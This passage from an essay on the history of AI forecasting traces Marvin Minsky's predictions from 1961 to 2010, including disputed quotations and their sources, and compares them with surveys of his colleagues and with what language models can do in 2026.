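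It was a fair question, because nobody can lose a bet that has no deadline. Pierce, who died in 2002, lived to see machines read print. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) lists reading machines for the blind among the everyday uses of AI. Those machines ran on much newer computers than the 704, so they don't strictly settle the bet. Minsky's larger suggestion about the 704 now looks far too hopeful. Muehlhauser points out that a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704, and companies train today's language models on thousands of chips that are faster still. A more efficient program might need much less computing power, but nobody has found one.

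Minsky made the second forecast, the famous one, in *Computation* (Minsky, 1967), a textbook on the theory of computing machines. He described a new technological revolution, "the mechanization of intellectual processes". He wrote that there were only beginnings so far, such as programs that played games, handled abstract mathematics or dealt with ordinary language. But he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

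Later writers usually shorten this sentence. American Heritage leaves out the words between "within a generation" and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence'". The full sentence is a little more cautious, since "few compartments" allows for some exceptions, but "I am convinced" makes it much firmer than the "may" of 1961. American Heritage follows the shortened quotation with a version of the remark about computers keeping people as pets, and gives no source for either.

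### What he said from 1982 onwards

By 1982 Minsky was saying that "the AI problem is one of the hardest science has ever undertaken." Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus quote this in their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, citing Gina Kolata's article "How Can Computers Get Common Sense?" (*Science*, 24 September 1982, p. 1237). Like the *Life* forecast, the quotation comes from a journalist's report, but it agrees with what Minsky was publishing himself. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he wrote that researchers were "nowhere near a clear and complete theory" of how minds work, and then added "yet".

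Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that Minsky's mood "changed completely in five years", but the two remarks are fifteen years apart. The mistake probably comes from their endnote, which dates his textbook to 1977 instead of 1967. Minsky had spent those years working on blocks, nursery rhymes and frames, so his change of tone was much less sudden than they suggest.

Minsky was also unimpressed by the AI boom of the 1980s, which was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules in one narrow field. According to a 1984 *Fortune* article quoted by Muehlhauser, he thought these systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques and that truly significant advances would need new breakthroughs. But he defended the field against complaints about slow progress in 1992, saying that researchers were still rapidly developing useful systems for recognizing patterns and supervising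 processes, according to MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography*.

The journalist John Horgan spent a day with Minsky at MIT in May 1993. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a revised version of his profile, Horgan (2026) recalls that a former associate of Minsky's warned him to ask whether Minsky meant his more outrageous remarks, and not to use one unless Minsky said it three times. The same advice might have helped Darrach in 1970. Horgan writes that Minsky expected people to "soon" create machines that could surpass them as scientists, but this is a paraphrase, so "soon" may be Horgan's word. Minsky blamed the field's troubles on "physics envy", the wish to reduce the brain to a few simple formulas.

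About four years later, around 1997, Minsky told another interviewer that researchers had built "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" and had not come very far toward a truly intelligent machine. The "generation" in his 1967 forecast was nearly over by then. American Scientist quotes the remark without naming the interviewer.

Minsky was more hopeful about his own plans. In an interview with Discover, from about 2007, he said that with five good programmers he could build the machine described in his book *The Emotion Machine* in "three to five years". He was estimating the time for one design, a program that could switch between many ways of thinking, although the estimate sounds like the *Life* forecast. He was also complaining that he couldn't get money for such work. Asked whether he ultimately wanted to reproduce a human being, he replied, "Or better," but didn't say how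 long that would take.

In PBS NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview of 3 November 2010, the producer suggested that the scientists at Dartmouth in 1956 had expected true AI in 10 or 15 years. Minsky replied that they had expected it in "maybe 30 or 40 years, within a human lifetime", which would have been 1986 to 1996. He still thought it could have happened by then. He blamed the delay on the economy, saying that the great industrial laboratories had disappeared and universities had stopped hiring his students. In 1982 he had called building an intelligent machine one of the hardest problems in science, but he now said, "I don't think it's so hard."

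Minsky's recollection of a 30- or 40-year estimate fits his published forecasts of 1961 and 1967 much better than the range of four to four hundred years that he claimed in 1997 does. Both recollections could be true, since they refer to different times, 1956 and about 1970, but he would have had to become much less certain in between, and the 1967 textbook shows no sign of that.

| Year | Claim | Where it comes from | Date implied |
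|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Machines "may surpass us" within "our lifetime" | Minsky's words, in Muehlhauser | Unclear |
| 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Minsky's own textbook | About 1997 |
| 1970 | Average human intelligence in three to eight years | Darrach; Minsky denied saying it | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1982 | AI is "one of the hardest" problems in science | Kolata's article, in Dreyfus and Dreyfus | None |
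| 1993 | Machines will soon surpass people as scientists | Horgan's paraphrase | None |
| About 1997 | AI has produced only "dumb specialists" | Minsky's words, in American Scientist | None |
| About 2007 | Five programmers could build his design in three to five years | Interview in Discover | None without the programmers |
| 2010 | Somebody may combine the existing methods soon, or in two generations | Interview with PBS NOVA | Any time up to about 2070 |

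### Which forecasts failed

Two of these dates have clearly passed. The disputed forecast expired in 1978, when no program could follow an ordinary children's story. The 1967 forecast expired in about 1997, if a generation is 30 years. Its wording makes it partly defensible, because by then computers could play chess at world-champion level and prove theorems. But language, vision and everyday reasoning are large compartments of intellect, and they were still mostly outside the machine's realm. Minsky conceded this in his remark about dumb specialists. Even if his description fits the AI of 2026, getting there took about two generations.

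"Within our lifetime" is harder to judge. If Minsky meant his own lifetime, he was wrong, because no machine had surpassed people in general intelligence when he died in January 2016. If he included the younger people listening to him, the period has not quite ended, since a student who was 20 in 1961 would be 85 in 2026. He also said only that machines "may" surpass us, which could hardly be proved wrong on either reading.

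### Was Minsky more optimistic than his colleagues?

Donald Michie's 1972 survey is the best comparison, because many researchers answered the same question in it. Minsky's "generation" had about 25 years left in 1972, which would have put him near the optimistic end of the 32% who expected adult human-level systems in 20 to 50 years. Anyone who accepted the *Life* timetable would have been among the 27% who expected them sooner.

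Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives the median answer as fifty years, or 2022. She counts 63 respondents and Muehlhauser counts 67, perhaps because a few people skipped the question. The form seems to have offered only five choices, so she suspects that some people who expected about 35 years rounded up to fifty. Even so, these researchers expected a longer wait than respondents to almost every later survey up to 2015. Most of Minsky's colleagues in 1972 were evidently more cautious than the famous quotations of the period suggest.

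Individual forecasts varied even more. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and causing an explosion in science. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

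The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group expected machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own only after 1980. He said that people and computers might think together for 15 years, or for "10 or 500". So a range as wide as McCarthy's was in print well before 1970. This makes Minsky's claim about four to four hundred years slightly easier to believe, although nothing shows that Minsky took such a range seriously at the time.

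### The five abilities, at the end of 2026

The forecast that Darrach printed came with five tests, from reading Shakespeare to having a fight.

Language models can now read Shakespeare. They can paraphrase a speech from *Hamlet*, explain the puns and argue about a character's motives, which many adults could not do. They can also tell jokes. Most of the jokes are not very good, but the forecast was only for a machine at the level of an average human being.

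There is no accepted test for skill at office politics. A chatbot can give sensible advice about a difficult colleague, but taking part would require more, such as remembering for months who owes whom a favor and noticing what people leave unsaid in a meeting.

To grease a car, the machine would have to find the grease fittings under one it had never seen, reach them and cope with a fitting that had rusted shut. A factory arm that greases the same part all day wouldn't pass, because the forecast was about general intelligence. Success with text and mathematics is no evidence that a robot can do that work, or that it can have a fight, if the word means a physical one. If it means a quarrel, a chatbot can already have one.

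The forecast in *Life* also had a second stage, in which the machine would educate itself and reach genius level within months. AI now helps to build AI, mainly by writing code, but engineers still direct the work.

### Did common sense arrive by Minsky's route?

Minsky told Discover that AI had developed backwards. Researchers had started with things people find hard, such as logic and calculus, then got stuck on the simple stories in a first-grade reader. "There's no machine today that can do that," he said. Three years later he told NOVA that any small child knows you can pull something with a string but not push it, and that he had heard of no machine that could answer a question that depended on knowing this.

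Minsky was right about the state of the field, and common sense remained a problem for another decade. Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (2020) describes how the AI researcher Gary Marcus made GPT-2, then a leading language model, look stupid in October 2019. The article's example of the missing common sense is that adding a match to a pile of wood makes a fire. Larger models of the same general kind now answer such questions easily and can explain why Mary wondered about the kite.

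During training, a program shows one of these models a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the network's connection strengths so that the right word becomes more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. To predict well after "She wondered if he would like a" in a story about a party, the network has to favor things people give as presents. It ends up with something that works much like the default values in a Minsky frame for birthday parties, but no programmer supplied the frame or chose the values.

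In 1973 Minsky and Papert argued that common-sense knowledge goes unrecorded because everybody already has it. Handbooks do leave it out, but people reveal much of it in passing when they write about other things. A 2012 American Scientist article made a similar point about translation programs that ignored grammar and counted which words went together in bilingual texts. The article argued that the rules of grammar are implicit in a large enough collection of sentences, which is where grammarians originally found them.

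Minsky still deserves credit for seeing, earlier than most, that a child's everyday knowledge would be harder to give a machine than a mathematician's skill. His view of meaning also suits language models rather well. In the 1982 essay he rejected strict definitions and wrote that the secret of what something means "lies in the ways that it connects" to everything else we know. A language model has no list of definitions either, and learns how to use a word from the words around it.

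He also did not think that programmers could do everything by hand. The same essay says that it was perhaps "most important of all" to make machines learn from their own experience, and he told Horgan that a machine based on a final theory of the mind would "start as a baby". His admirers could add that many AI systems of 2026 combine a language model with search engines, calculators and other programs, which is a little like the mixture of methods he always recommended.

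The case against his remedy is stronger. In an article on computer interfaces from around 2000, Minsky was still calling for "great libraries of commonsense knowledge". But his estimates of the size required grew. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that he had once hoped a few hundred thousand facts would do. In the Discover interview, he guessed that a person has perhaps 50 million "little anecdotes or entries", and he admitted that nobody knew how people find the five or ten that matter in a given situation. Douglas Lenat's team in Texas had been writing down such knowledge since 1984 and had a couple of million items. Minsky thought even this collection lacked the right answers to questions a three-year-old might ask, such as why people want to stay dry in the rain but not in the shower.

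Dreyfus and Dreyfus had predicted this trouble. They argued that common sense might be a skill, based on whole patterns, that a child picks up over years of playing with liquids and solids, and that there might be no theory of it to write down. The success of neural networks supports them on this. However, they also suspected that a network would need a humanlike body, needs and emotions to generalize as people do, and language models have learned a great deal of common sense without any of these.

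Shannon may have come closest to predicting what happened. On the 1961 panel, he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. That description fits neural networks fairly well, but he was wrong about the hardware, because they run on ordinary digital chips.

Minsky had built a small neural network in 1951 and knew the idea well, but he told Discover that neural networks were making little progress because they were "fairly simple", and that they couldn't do logical reasoning. Neural networks in 2026 write mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. In the 1970s he had wanted researchers to work out how to represent common-sense knowledge before they tried to have a machine learn it. Machines learned it before researchers had worked that out, and researchers are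 still trying to find out how the machines represent it.
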